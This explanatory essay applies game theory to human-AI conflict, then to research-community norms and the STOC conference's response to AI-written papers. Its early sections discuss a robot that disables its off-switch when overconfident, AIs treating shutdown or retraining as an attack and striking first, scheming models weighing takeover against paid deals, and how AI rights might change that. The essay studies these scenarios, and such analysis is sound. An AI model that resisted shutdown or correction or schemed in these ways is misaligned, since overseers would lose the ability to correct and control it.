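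| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Act | Wait, if the person never errs | Wait, if the person errs 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 5.5 |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 8.5 |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 9.4 |

The argument in the 2016 paper therefore depends on the person being somewhat rational as well as on the robot being unsure of its objectives, and the paper recommends designing systems with that uncertainty.

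The robot's beliefs may be wrong. Suppose it is 99 percent confident that its actions are good when only 40 percent of them are, and the person errs 5 percent of the time. The robot expects an average of 9.8 from acting and 9.4 from waiting, so it bypasses the person. The true averages are −2 for acting and 3.5 for waiting. More evidence may not help. A robot that starts by giving zero probability to what the person really wants will never raise that probability, whatever it observes, and may grow more certain of a wrong answer.

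A designer could penalize the robot for disabling the switch. In this example, any penalty above 0.5 would make it wait, however confident it was. But the penalty has to rise with the stakes and the rate of human error, and the designer has to make the robot act to avoid it.

### Conflict, with legal rights as the way out

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) models a game between humanity and AIs, each treated as a single actor, without assuming that they share a goal. The AIs have their own goals, plan strategically and are moderately powerful, meaning that people can't reliably control them but could still defeat them in a war. Each side can attack or ignore the other. Shutting down or retraining an AI counts as an attack, and so does anything an AI does to disempower people permanently.

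| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AIs ignore** | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, and Salib and Goldstein argue that current law helps create it. A company owns its AI and gains by switching from a system that shares 40 percent of the company's goals to one that shares 80 percent. Threatening the AI with penalties adds little, because it already expects to be shut down. They acknowledge that the payoffs could be different. The game would be a stag hunt if a one-sided attack brought less than 3,000, and chicken if war left both sides with less than 0.

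In the model, giving AIs a right not to be deleted leads humans to exploit them instead of destroying them. The AIs obey and get 1,500, while humans get 3,500. This works only if the AIs get more than the 1,000 they could expect from fighting and humans get more than the 3,000 they would have by leaving the AIs alone. If a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no split of that amount could meet both conditions. Humans would also gain by breaking their promise not to delete the AIs, so the AIs would have reason to doubt it.

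Salib and Goldstein propose that AIs be able to make contracts, own property and sue. A contract not to fight would be worthless, because after a war there might be no court left to enforce it. But courts can enforce small trades, such as computing power for a vaccine. Without a court, each trade is a prisoner's dilemma. If cheats have to pay damages, each side does best by honouring the deal, whatever the other does. In their model, each trade gives each side a payoff of 3, so 1,667 trades are worth more than a surprise attack, which gives 5,000.

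The result, as they point out, is a stag hunt, and the trust required depends on how much future trade is worth:

| Value of future trade to each side | Chance that the other side will trade needed |
|---|---|
| 5,001 | 99.9% |
| 6,000 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 17% |
| 100,000 | 1% |

At 1,667 trades, peace is an equilibrium but a very fragile one. It becomes risk-dominant only above 2,000.

Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting and remark that it would generally just mean more trades were needed. But more trades are not always enough. If each trade has a probability δ of being followed by another, the expected total is 3/(1 − δ), which reaches 5,000 only if δ is at least 99.94 percent. Both sides must therefore expect well over a thousand further trades at every point.

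Other legal papers vary the proposal. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) also suggests that a stable legal status could encourage AIs to cooperate. It notes that people can take an AI offline temporarily without permanently harming it, so its rights need not conflict with safety. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) would use due process to weigh rights against safety, but concedes that humans would have to accept the burden and AIs the limits on their freedom. *Against Coercion* (2026) would give AIs inalienable ownership of their weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and of the computing power they need. That fits poorly with Salib and Goldstein's plan to make rights conditional on good behaviour, since a system whose computers nobody can take away has less to lose by misbehaving.

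A commenter on *Beyond Control*, a LessWrong post in favour of AI rights, raised the most serious objection, that an economy run by AIs might outgrow humanity until it could ignore people. Salib and Goldstein reply by appealing to *comparative advantage*. Suppose that in an hour an AI can produce 100 units of research or 50 of maintenance, and a person can produce 1 or 5. The AI is better at both, but the person's 5 units of maintenance free six minutes of the AI's time, in which it can produce 10 units of research. Any payment between 1 and 10 units of research for that hour of maintenance benefits both.

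This protects people only while their work is worth more to the AI than the energy and land those people use, as Salib and Goldstein recognize for energy. If AIs could outbid people for farmland, people could go hungry without any AI attacking them or anyone breaking a contract.

### Deals with systems that may be misaligned

A developer could start trading with its own AI before any legislature acts. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers*, by Julian Stastny, Olli Järviniemi and Buck Shlegeris, concerns systems that conspire against their developers but have little chance of taking over. In its opening scenario, set in March 2028, a leading lab has automated software engineering, and its safety team can't tell whether the model doing the work is scheming. The developer might pay such a model to reveal its misalignment, which could help stop a more dangerous successor. Shlegeris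 adds, in *Linkpost* (2025), that AIs powerful enough to take over probably wouldn't want this kind of deal.

A simple calculation shows why. Suppose a takeover is worth 100 to the system and a failed attempt is worth nothing. If the system thinks there is only an even chance that the developer will pay, the offer must be worth more than twice the expected value of an attempt:

| Chance that a takeover succeeds | Offer needed |
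|---|---|
| 2% | More than 4 |
| 30% | More than 60 |
| 60% | More than 120, which is more than everything |

How much humans must offer the system also depends on what it wants. A commenter on *Making deals with early schemers* pointed out that very little would satisfy a system whose wants are bounded or that values each additional resource less than the last. For example, a system that would get 90 percent of the value of a takeover from 1 percent of all resources would accept that 1 percent rather than attempt a takeover with a 40 percent chance of success.

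When a developer offers to pay an AI system for confessing that it is misaligned, trust is harder to arrange than the price. The system has to confess first, and the developer can then use the evidence to delete or retrain it. Hume's two farmers face the same problem, because the one who helps first cannot be sure the other will return the help. The AI also cannot sue if the developer breaks its promise, and it may suspect that the offer is a test. The developer cannot be sure that a confession is true or complete. An aligned system might even claim to be misaligned to collect the payment.

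Commenters suggested several partial remedies. One was to let the system consider the offer somewhere demonstrably private, since it may not dare to think about confessing if the developer could be reading its thoughts. Another, from the LessWrong discussion of *Making deals with early schemers*, was to pay something for an admission and more for compelling evidence. The developer could also treat acceptance of a deal as a sign of scheming, and use it to study which kinds of training make scheming less likely. But acceptance becomes weaker evidence of scheming as the offer becomes more attractive to honest systems.

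*A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* proposes avoiding long-term promises where possible and prioritizing deals that both sides can complete and verify soon. This reduces the need for trust but limits the developer to offering what it can hand over now, which may have little value to a system whose goals lie decades ahead.

### Many people with many AI systems

The first three models treat the human side as a single person, company or species. If two users instead face the original prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, and each delegates the choice to a perfectly faithful AI agent, both agents defect. Making them more faithful would not change their choices. They would cooperate if each gave the other user's payoff more than half the weight it gave its own user's, but then neither would be serving only its own user.

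Hammond and colleagues argue that alignment is not enough, because agents aligned with different people can still fight if those people's interests diverge. They divide the failures into three kinds. In *miscoordination*, agents with the same goal fail to cooperate, for instance because their strategies are incompatible. In *conflict*, agents with different goals fail to cooperate. In *collusion*, agents cooperate in unwanted ways. Conventions and communication can help with miscoordination, while conflict also calls for trust or changed incentives.

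Aligning each system separately leaves two further risks. Errors that are tolerable in one system can compound across a network, and a group may develop dangerous capabilities or goals that none of its members has. According to Hammond and colleagues, AI systems already trade million-dollar assets and recommend actions to commanders in battle, yet developers test them in isolation. The researchers recommend testing systems together and developing secure protocols for interactions between them.

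Contracts, courts and elections already manage conflicts of interest among people, and they may be the right kind of remedy for conflicts involving AI agents, but too slow. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) expects agents that are even moderately aligned with their owners to compete and cooperate much as people do, but warns that they may do so faster and on a larger scale. Agents that constantly search for better offers could also destabilize markets that would otherwise settle into cooperation. Cooperation in a repeated dilemma depends on the chance of another round with the same partner, and easy switching lowers that chance.

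### Moral answers as focal points

People and AIs with different goals might still coordinate on simple norms that all of them can recognize. In *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal*, Critch (2026) develops this idea from a puzzle in which two people have to meet in Paris without communicating. Most choose the Eiffel Tower. They are more confident when each knows the other is guessing too, and more confident still when ten strangers join in, because the most common answer in a large group is easier to predict.

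Critch applies the same reasoning to moral questions. In his thought experiment, every member of a population is asked separately whether something is good or bad, and all of them know that everyone is trying to give the most common answer. The most common answer is the population's *Schelling answer*. In the "cosmic" version, the population includes every plausible intelligent civilization.

Critch uses the example of stealing, defined roughly as taking resources across another agent's boundary, without permission, in a way that upsets stable expectations. There is a short argument that a norm against stealing helps civilizations survive, but no comparably simple argument for the opposite norm. Anyone looking for the common answer can notice this difference and expect others to notice it, so "bad" becomes the focal point. By similar reasoning, Critch concludes that mutually beneficial trade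 is Schelling-good and that permanently excluding either humans or AIs from cooperation is Schelling-bad.

These are claims about what agents would answer, not about what is right or how anyone behaves. Critch recalls communities where everybody knew they were expected to call premarital sex "bad", but most people had premarital sex anyway. Simple arguments can also mislead. Suppose 10 percent of a population says "good" for a simple reason, 20 percent says "bad" for a simple reason, and 70 percent says "good" for a reason too complex for us to follow. We might wrongly pick "bad" because we can follow only the simple reasons.

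Several readers doubted that the method extends to the whole cosmos. Wei Dai observed that people who use coding agents routinely terminate them and reclaim their resources. A civilization of agents all aligned to one superintelligence might approve of this, or never consider it a moral question. Critch replied that the essay only stipulates a shared wish to agree and does not assume real agents have one. This corrects a misreading but does not address Dai's main doubt, whether stealing would be a salient question for such a civilization.

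A Parisian reader thought first of the square in front of Notre-Dame. When he put the puzzle to Google's Gemini, the answer was the Eiffel Tower in English and Notre-Dame in French. One informal test proves little, but it illustrates that focal points depend on who is asked and on the language of the question.

Another commenter found such norms plausible between parties within a few orders of magnitude of each other in power, but wanted a stronger reason to think they would protect something like grass. Critch answered that weak protection is different from none. That may be little comfort to people if AI systems become as much more powerful than humans as humans are than grass.

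A focal point helps players who already want to coordinate, so it could help humans and AIs in a stag hunt or a bargaining problem. Salib and Goldstein see a similar role for law, as a public signal that humans intend to trade. But neither a focal point nor a signal changes the payoffs, so in a prisoner's dilemma an AI could correctly identify the focal point and still attack.

### When the payoffs don't stay fixed

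Most of these models take each side's goals as given, but designers partly choose an AI's goals. In Salib and Goldstein's original game, an AI that valued humans' payoffs at more than two thirds of its own would never attack, whatever humans did, so humans could safely shut it down. Designers who couldn't achieve that might aim for a system with limited wants, because humans would have to offer it less in a bargain.

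Designers have to shape an AI's payoffs before it can resist retraining. Retraining counts as an attack in the model, so after that point changing the payoffs is a move in the game rather than a step that precedes it. Designers also need a way to check that training produced the goals they intended. The off-switch game is useful as a design target, and the other models describe what may happen if designers miss it.

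Power can also shift. Salib and Goldstein imagine a war that would destroy 20 percent of all resources, with each side equally likely to win. If total resources are worth 100, fighting is worth an expected 40 to each side, and peace saves 20 for them to bargain over. If humans expect the AIs' chance of winning to rise to 90 percent, a later war would be worth 72 to the AIs and 8 to humans, and humans could hope for at most 28 from a settlement. Like the rival of a rising state in Fearon's account of war, humans would then do better to fight now, for an expected 40, unless the AIs can commit in advance to a better settlement. The AIs can foresee this, which gives them a reason to strike first.

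Growth from trade can offset the shift only if it is large. A 28 percent share of the new total is worth more than 40 percent of the old one only if total resources grow by at least 43 percent. If humans expect to be pushed down to 8 percent, resources must grow fivefold to offset the loss.

Salib and Goldstein conclude that rights matter only for moderately powerful AIs. People can control weaker systems without them, and systems strong enough to win with almost no losses have little reason to respect them. Rights could even increase the danger if a moderately powerful AI used its earnings to become unstoppable. Salib and Goldstein would therefore deny AIs any right to improve or copy themselves freely or to keep their activities private, and would forbid them to invest in weapons or political influence. They also recommend strengthening human defences so that an AI would still lose heavily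 by attacking. The restrictions on AIs work only while people can detect violations and impose penalties that would deter the AI, so people would have to introduce them before the balance of power shifts.

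## Which game describes norm-setting in technical communities?

Researchers set many of their own rules about what to publish, how to run a meeting and how many papers to send to a conference, without courts or governments. A rule becomes a *norm* when members of a group expect each other to follow it. People who propose a new norm often see those who ignore it as defectors in a prisoner's dilemma. On LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers write, contributors have argued for years about whether that is the right game to describe norm-setting.

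### Stag and rabbit

Duncan Sabien, who had run a shared house with demanding commitments, came to prefer the stag hunt as a model, and replaced "cooperate" and "defect" with "stag" and "rabbit". Both choices are useful, but rabbit is safer because a hunter can catch one alone. Raymond Arnold built on this idea in *The Schelling Choice is “Rabbit”, not “Stag”* (2019), arguing that people in a modern Western community should expect others to choose rabbit unless somebody has gotten everyone to agree on stag.

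On this view, a tenant who promises to pay the rent on time and then doesn't has defected. Someone who vaguely agrees to a big project, planning to give it one hour when the organizer expects ten, has chosen rabbit but hasn't defected. The same is true of someone who would welcome a new norm but won't accept its burdens until enough others are ready to.

Sabien describes how the misunderstanding gets worse. A "White Knight" thinks it is obviously time to hunt stag, works hard at it and feels betrayed whenever someone doesn't. The others feel judged by a standard they never accepted. After enough failures, the White Knight may burn out and become a "Black Knight", who protects their own resources and resents it when people call caution defection. Sabien thinks the Black Knight is wrong too, because some gains require everyone to commit fully.

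### The five hunters

In Sabien's example, five hunters share everything they catch. Hunting stag costs each hunter 5 points, and a stag is worth 50, but it escapes if even one of them goes after a rabbit instead. Hunting rabbit costs 1 point and always brings in 3. One hunter's net payoffs are:

| | All four others hunt stag | One other hunts rabbit | All four others hunt rabbit |
|---|---|---|---|
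| **Hunt stag** | 5 | −4.4 | −2.6 |
| **Hunt rabbit** | −0.4 | 0.2 | 2 |

Choosing stag gains 5.4 points if all four others do the same. Otherwise it loses 4.6, however many others hunt rabbit. It is worthwhile only if the chance that all four join is at least 4.6/(4.6 + 5.4) = 0.46. If they decide independently, each must be about 82 percent likely to join, since 0.82⁴ is roughly 0.46. At the same threshold, a norm that needed ten people would require each of the other nine to be 92 percent likely to join, and one that needed a hundred people would require over 99 percent. Group size had the same effect in the weakest-link experiments.

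Sharing the rabbits makes hunting stag look more attractive than it often is. If all hunters kept the rabbits they caught, hunting rabbit would yield 2 whatever the others did. Hunting stag would then be worthwhile only if there were at least a 70 percent chance that all four join, which means each must be about 91 percent likely to join. This version is closer to most norms, because people who ignore a costly norm usually keep the time they save.

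With sharing, the example also contains a real prisoner's dilemma that is easy to miss. A hunter gives up 1 point to hunt a rabbit and gets only 0.6 back. Anyone who could stay at home and still collect a share would do better than by hunting rabbit, but if everyone stayed at home, they would all get nothing. Staying at home would therefore be defecting in a way that hunting rabbit is not.

The hunters also start with different reserves:

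| Hunter | At the start | All hunt stag | All hunt rabbit | Only Blake hunts rabbit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alexis | 15 | 20 | 17 | 10.6 |
| Blake | 12 | 17 | 14 | 11.6 |
| Cameron | 9 | 14 | 11 | 4.6 |
| Dallas | 6 | 11 | 8 | 1.6 |
| Elliott | 5 | 10 | 7 | 0.6 |

After one failed hunt, Elliott doesn't have the 1 point needed to hunt rabbit. If being unable to hunt rabbit means losing another 20 points, the value of ten future rabbit hunts, Elliott should choose stag only when each of the others is about 95 percent reliable. Alexis could still hunt rabbit after two failures, and may see Elliott's caution as a lack of commitment. In a research community, a tenured professor and a doctoral student can disagree about a risky new norm for the same reason, although both want it to succeed.

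### What to do about it

Arnold advises choosing rabbit by default and looking for improvements that need little coordination. Some of these, such as showing that one is trustworthy, also make a later stag hunt easier. He tries to keep about 30 percent of his resources in reserve, enough to absorb three major surprises, and stops helping others if he stays below that level for long.

Anyone who wants a stag hunt has to create *common knowledge*, meaning that everyone knows about the plan, knows that the others know, and so on. This is hard, and one person's extra effort can't substitute for it. A determined person can put in all 100 hours that a project needs, but can't adopt a norm on behalf of everyone else. Sabien observes that mission statements and company handbooks partly create a shared understanding, but take a lot of resources. Public statements can also help. John Schulman, chief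 scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed *Pacing the Frontier* because it "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms".

Arnold also recommends occasional "Kickstarters for Stag Hunts", named after the website where backers pay only if a project reaches its funding target. Economists call this kind of conditional pledge an *assurance contract*. Suppose the five hunters can each sign a promise to hunt stag if all five sign, and to hunt rabbit otherwise. If everyone keeps the promise, a hunter who signs gets 5 if all the others sign and 2 if any of them doesn't. A hunter who refuses gets 2 either way, so signing is never worse than refusing, even for someone who doubts the others will sign.

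A signer gains nothing if somebody else refuses and the target is missed, so a pessimist may not bother to sign. In 1998 the economist Alexander Tabarrok proposed paying signers a small bonus in that case. This gives even a pessimist a reason to sign, but somebody has to fund the bonus.

### Do conditional pledges work?

If nobody can enforce the pledge, the hunters still have to believe that the others will keep it, and the same 82 percent threshold applies. But even unenforced promises can help in a stag hunt, as Boczoń and colleagues found when they let players talk before a repeated dilemma.

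Pledges work less well when a project can succeed without everyone. Suppose four of the five hunters are enough to catch the stag, but all five share it. A hunter who expects the other four to catch it gets 9.6 by hunting rabbit and only 5 by joining them. Each hunter would like to be the one who stays out, as in the game of chicken. An organizer can prevent this by requiring all five signatures, but then any one person can block the project.

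Robyn Dawes and colleagues tested this problem in 1986. They gave each member of a seven-person group $5 to keep or contribute, and paid everyone $10 if enough people contributed. Refunding contributions when the group fell short did little to increase giving, while requiring everyone to contribute if the group reached its target helped much more. The refund removed the fear of contributing in vain, but people could still keep their $5 while others contributed. Later experiments with different payoffs found larger benefits from refunds, so a pledge's success probably depends on how tempting it is to let others contribute.

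People may also sign and not follow through. The Free State Project asked libertarians to promise to move to New Hampshire within five years once 20,000 people had signed. It reached that number in 2016, but by 2022 only about 6,000 participants had moved. Moving was expensive, and nobody could enforce the promise. It was at least easy to tell who had moved, whereas with a conditional pause in AI development, as Irving objected, even the evidence that others have met the condition would be ambiguous.

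### Norms that don't need everyone

Some readers on LessWrong thought the stag hunt had replaced one misleading model with another. In a strict stag hunt, one absence ruins the effort and everyone reveals their choice at once. Few real projects are that fragile. If only one person comes to a new meetup, they lose an evening, but the group can still grow from there. People who assume they need everyone may give up on something three of them could have started.

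Other norms, such as keeping careful notes or checking a calculation twice, benefit a researcher even if no colleague follows them. Anyone who understands the benefits of such a norm has a reason to adopt it, so its advocates need to explain it rather than get everyone to start at the same time.

One critic proposed a model in which *n* hunters catch *n*^1.1 stags. If they share equally, a lone hunter gets one stag, each of five hunters gets 1.17 and each of a hundred gets 1.58. Coordination helps a little, but the critic thought it was usually not worth giving up other goals for. In a research community, it matters more that everyone tries to find the correct theory of hunting than that everyone uses the same one.

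The model also shows how a shared norm can keep a group using a worse method. Suppose a researcher discovers a method that is 20 percent better than the group's. Using it alone brings 1.2 stags, while keeping the old method in a group of seven brings 1.21, so the researcher does better not to switch. In a group of a hundred, each person would gain 0.32 stags if everyone switched, but the first to switch would lose 0.38. Even this mild benefit from coordination can therefore prevent larger groups from adopting a better method. Pressure to conform would make the problem worse, since it also penalizes people who try alternatives.

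### When people want different norms

Arnold's own example of a stag hunt involves a conflict over which norm to choose. His team set aside Fridays to discuss strategy. Arnold thought the conversations meandered, complained about it, then took out a laptop and mostly stopped listening. This felt like punishment to a colleague who needed meandering conversation to work through doubts and reach a firm decision. The colleague thought the meetings Arnold admired, which produced documents full of ideas, were mediocre.

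In Arnold's description, the stag is the deliberate choice and enforcement of shared conversational norms. But the two men preferred different norms, so their disagreement was closer to a battle of the sexes. Building trust could not have settled it, because neither doubted that the other would take part. They made progress by finding out what each wanted from the meeting and considering ways to combine the two, such as open discussion that ends with clear next steps. As in Demski's argument about repeated dilemmas, agreeing to cooperate does not settle which form of cooperation to choose.

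*The Prototypical Negotiation Game* (Wentworth, 2021) treats norms as a negotiation among many people. It starts with two friends who want to meet in New York, one at the Central Park Zoo and the other in Chinatown, who each want to travel as little as possible. They can phone each other and agree on the midpoint, but each gains by lying about where they are. If both expect lies, neither believes the other, and the Empire State Building becomes a useful meeting place because lying can't change where it is. They rely on this focal point because they don't trust each other, even though they can talk.

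One friend can also win such a negotiation by texting "phone dying, meet at central park zoo" and switching off the phone, which works like throwing the steering wheel out of the window in a game of chicken. A shop owner does something similar by hiring a clerk who has no authority to change prices.

People can also try to move the focal point. If people from the two ends of the city had to meet often enough, each group might put up billboards for its own meeting place or build a taller tower. Wentworth sees social media posts that condemn everyone who breaks some norm as attempts to move the focal point. Most people would accept almost any norm to avoid constant quarrels, but they prefer some norms to others, so campaigning for one can provoke a campaign for its rival. The losses from competing campaigns can exceed the difference in value between the norms.

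### What philosophers mean by a norm

Philosophers had already drawn several of these distinctions. David Lewis's *Convention* (1969) defines a convention as a pattern of behaviour that people prefer to follow as long as others do, and expect others to follow, when all this is common knowledge. Driving on the left is an example. Conventions need little enforcement once they exist because people's interests mostly coincide.

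Edna Ullmann-Margalit's *The Emergence of Norms* (1977) matches different norms to different games. Some norms keep people cooperating in situations like the prisoner's dilemma, usually with the help of sanctions, while others solve coordination problems. She also describes *norms of partiality*, which protect an arrangement that favours one side. Property rules, for example, help owners keep what they have. On this account, some people may want to replace a norm even if it is stable and everybody follows it.

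In *The Grammar of Society* (2006), Cristina Bicchieri explains how a norm can change the game. People follow a *social norm* if they believe that enough others follow it and that enough others expect them to, and may punish them if they don't. People who hold both beliefs and care about the norm prefer to cooperate even where their material payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma, so the game they are playing is closer to a stag hunt. A newcomer who doesn't know the norm still faces a prisoner's dilemma.

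Bicchieri and Erte Xiao later studied what happens when the two beliefs conflict. They told people who were dividing money either what others had done or what others thought was right. When the two conflicted, people's choices followed what they expected others to do. A reformer might therefore persuade more people with a list of colleagues who already follow a norm than with a longer list of those who only endorse it.

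### When papers became cheap

In 2026, theoretical computer scientists had to replace a norm with rules. The program committee of STOC, a leading conference in the field, wrote in *Explaining the New Policies* that authors used to moderate themselves because they knew the conference had a high bar. AI had made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them, and the committee did not expect the same restraint from people unfamiliar with the field's standards. In Bicchieri's terms, these newcomers lacked the beliefs the norm depended on.

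STOC had received about 800 papers in each of the two previous years. Submissions to two other theory conferences had grown in a year, by 50 percent at SODA and 66 percent at ITCS, and those to ICLR, a machine learning conference, had tripled to 60,000. STOC's 99-member committee expected between 1,200 and 1,600 papers, or perhaps many more without new rules. It limited each author to five papers, ended anonymous submission, made all submissions public and required a video of an author explaining each paper. Authors and reviewers could use AI. In November, STOC's public list still showed 1,665 papers.

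A simple model shows how cheap papers could have caused this. Suppose that 800 authors compete for 200 places, and that every paper has the same chance. If each author submits one paper, each expects 0.25 acceptances. An author who submits two while the rest submit one expects 0.5. If everyone submits two, they are back to 0.25 each, with twice as much work for authors and reviewers, and anyone who still submits only one expects 0.125. The best choice depends on the cost of the second paper, measured in acceptances:

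| Cost of the second paper | Best reply if the others submit one | Best reply if the others submit two | Game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.25 | One | One | Restraint is dominant |
| 0.125 to 0.25 | Two | One | Like chicken |
| Below 0.125 | Two | Two | Prisoner's dilemma |

When a paper took months to write, authors had good reason to submit only their best work, whatever others did. AI makes papers faster to write, which turns the same competition into a prisoner's dilemma. The old restraint may therefore have depended less on a norm than the committee supposed. If so, teaching newcomers the field's standards would not restore it. The model exaggerates the temptation to submit weak papers if reviewers can reliably reject them, but a surge in submissions leaves reviewers less time for each one.

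In a prisoner's dilemma, a voluntary promise to submit fewer papers would probably fail, while an enforced limit can work without trust if it is low enough. At least one author's name appears on exactly five of the listed papers, so the cap of five per author probably holds some people back. But 800 authors could submit 4,000 papers between them within the cap, and it does not limit the number of new authors. The increase to 1,665 papers does not prove that the cap failed, since nobody knows how many would have arrived without it. The final number may also be lower, because STOC's *Author Video Instructions* treat any paper without a video by November 16 as withdrawn.

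The cap affects people unequally. Four colleagues who write everything together can submit five papers in total, while four who work alone can submit twenty. In *The New STOC Rules for the AI Era* (Computational Complexity, 2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow worried that the cap might hurt students whose advisors are on many papers.

The video addresses the problem better because it makes submitting a paper harder mostly for people who don't understand the work. Fortnow expected it to add some friction, and thought that faking one with AI would be too expensive for now. But he feared that judging papers by their videos would disadvantage authors who aren't native English speakers. That fear is more serious now, because the committee had described the paper as the main thing under review, but its later instructions allow reviewers to reject a paper solely for a poor talk, without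 considering the paper's technical merits.

The public posting also has drawbacks. Authors used to be able to submit early results and extend them before publication, because reviewers were not supposed to build on unpublished work. STOC's call for papers required authors to post each paper publicly before the deadline. Fortnow thought some authors would now hold papers back or use AI to finish the extensions sooner.

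Theorists who agree that there are too many papers can still disagree about what the rules should protect. The committee lists two purposes for a conference, selecting the best papers and giving researchers a place to meet. Fortnow would put more weight on bringing people together. In *TCS, AI, and the Adults in the Room*, Canonne (2026) urges senior researchers to work out what they value first, and asks whether the field exists to investigate fundamental questions, spread knowledge, train students or solve society's problems. This disagreement is a bargaining problem, which more enforcement would not solve. A program committee can settle it for one conference by voting, but a community without such a body, like the readers of LessWrong, has to persuade people or wait for a focal point to emerge.

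### Changing what the papers are for

Authors want many papers partly because employers count them. Fortnow (2026) reports in *How Will We Judge?* that a group of theory faculty has asked hiring committees to consider at most three of each candidate's works produced since July 2026, plus any number of earlier ones. The group also wants committees to test candidates' understanding of those works more thoroughly, for example by having them explain their results at a blackboard.

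In *The New Hiring/Job Search Meta* (2026), Sophie Huiberts argues that departments gain from such a rule even if others don't adopt it. She expects them to attract careful researchers, while departments that count papers are left with people who split their work into as many papers as possible. If so, departments are not in a stag hunt and don't need a conditional pledge. German and Dutch funding agencies already judge candidates by a few selected publications. Every hiring committee Huiberts has served on asked for three papers, though only one or two of the jobs she applied for did. When a colleague on a committee starts counting papers anyway, a reminder that the institution has signed a public declaration against it usually embarrasses them into silence. This is one person's experience, but it illustrates well the kind of expectation Bicchieri describes.

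The rule must spread further to change applicants' behavior than to change departments'. Huiberts reasons that a fourth paper is worth writing only if it is better than one of the best three, which is true for someone who applies only where the rule is in force. Suppose an extra weak paper would be worth ten hours of an applicant's time if every employer counted papers. If half of them stop counting, it is worth five hours. An applicant who needs a week to write the paper won't write it, but one who can produce it with AI in an hour still gains until 90 percent of employers have stopped. The less time a paper takes to write, the more departments must adopt the rule before it removes the incentive to flood conferences.

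Departments must also read the papers they ask for. When Fortnow was a department chair, he had faculty candidates submit a single paper, and he is not sure that every paper was read.

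## How can one tell which game one is in?

Parties to a real dispute seldom have a payoff table. They have to work out which game they are in from what they know of each other's aims. Mistakes can be costly, as when a promise to swerve encourages the other driver to go straight. Five questions help:

1. What is the best reply to a cooperator?
2. What is the best reply to a defector?
3. Do the parties rank the good outcomes alike?
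4. Will they meet again?
5. Can anyone verify what each party did?

### What the answers suggest

If both parties give the same answers about their best replies, those answers identify the game:

| Reply to a cooperator | Reply to a defector | Game | Main obstacle | What helps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defect | Defect | Prisoner's dilemma | Temptation | Penalties, or the prospect of losing future cooperation |
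| Cooperate | Defect | Stag hunt | Distrust | Assurance, or a visible first move |
| Defect | Cooperate | Chicken | Each waits for the other to yield | A mediator, or taking turns |
| Cooperate | Cooperate | Concord | Parties may misjudge their own interests | Information |

Bruns's shortcut is to look only at the outcomes where both parties make the same move. In a stag hunt, mutual cooperation is the best outcome for each party. In chicken, mutual defection is the worst. Both statements are true of Concord and neither is true of the prisoner's dilemma. People can often name their best and worst outcomes even when they can't rank everything in between.

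Deadlock can look like a prisoner's dilemma on either test. Ruling it out requires checking whether both parties would prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.

In pure coordination and the battle of the sexes, no move counts as defection, and the best reply is to match the other party. The remaining questions then matter more, as they do whenever a repeated game allows several agreements:

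| Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| Do the parties rank the good outcomes alike? | A message or a focal point may be enough | They need a way to choose, such as a coin toss or a bargaining rule |
| Will they meet again? | Each can punish a defector by ending cooperation | In a prisoner's dilemma, someone else has to enforce the agreement |
| Can anyone verify what each party did? | Penalties and retaliation can work | Verification has to come first, unless neither party is tempted to cheat |

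### An example: sharing safety findings

Suppose two AI developers each have a finding about how to make models safer, and must decide whether to pass it on. Cobben and colleagues treat the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt, and sharing findings sounds similar. But the game depends on what the developers have found. The payoffs here are only illustrative:

| Situation | T | R | P | S | Game |
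|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The findings are unrelated | 3 | 1 | 0 | −2 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| The findings are worth more together | 3 | 4 | 0 | −2 | Stag hunt |
| Both found the same flaw, and one warning is enough | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 | Chicken |
| Each gains from making its rival safer | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 | Concord |

When the findings are unrelated, a developer gains 3 from receiving one and loses 2 from giving one away, because that helps a competitor. If combining the findings produces a better safety test, worth another 3 to each developer, the game becomes a stag hunt. A developer should then share if it thinks the other is at least two-thirds likely to share.

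If both developers have found the same flaw, a public warning is worth 3 to each. A developer that warns alone loses 2, perhaps because the warning draws attention to its own product, and each loses 1 if they warn together. Each would therefore rather let the other speak up. In the last case, an accident at either company would damage both, so making its rival safer is worth 3 to a developer that shares, and sharing is worthwhile whatever the rival does.

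The developers may also disagree about the terms of sharing. A company with a large safety team might want to trade findings one for one, while a smaller company might want both to share everything. Neither proposal is a defection, and penalties wouldn't resolve the disagreement.

If the findings are unrelated but new ones keep arriving, the developers are in a repeated dilemma. Sharing can be an equilibrium if the chance of another exchange is at least two thirds, and is risk-dominant if that chance is at least 80 percent. These figures assume that each developer can tell when the other withholds a finding, which is doubtful, since a rival may never learn that the finding exists.

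Verification does not have to be perfect, however. If the chance of another exchange is always 90 percent, the developers can expect nine more after the current one. Withholding a finding gains a developer 2 points now. If the other developer finds out and ends the arrangement, the one who withheld loses 1 point in each later exchange, or 9 points on average. Withholding is worthwhile only if the chance of discovery is below 2/9, or about 22 percent. If the chance of another exchange is 80 percent, the expected loss is only 4 points, so the chance of discovery has to be at least 50 percent to remove the incentive to withhold.

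### When the parties give different answers

The two parties may not have the same kind of payoffs. Bruns maps the games that result when one player has the payoffs of one game and the other has those of another. Comparing best replies shows what happens:

| First party's payoffs | Second party's payoffs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Both defect |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken | The first defects and the second yields |
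| Prisoner's dilemma | Concord | The first defects and the second still cooperates |
| Stag hunt | Chicken | No stable outcome unless they randomize |
| Stag hunt | Concord | Both cooperate, if the first understands the second's position |
| Chicken | Concord | The first defects and the second still cooperates |

In the first pairing, the stag hunter is right to distrust the other party, so it would be a mistake to reassure the stag hunter. Penalizing only the other party for defecting could turn the game into an ordinary stag hunt.

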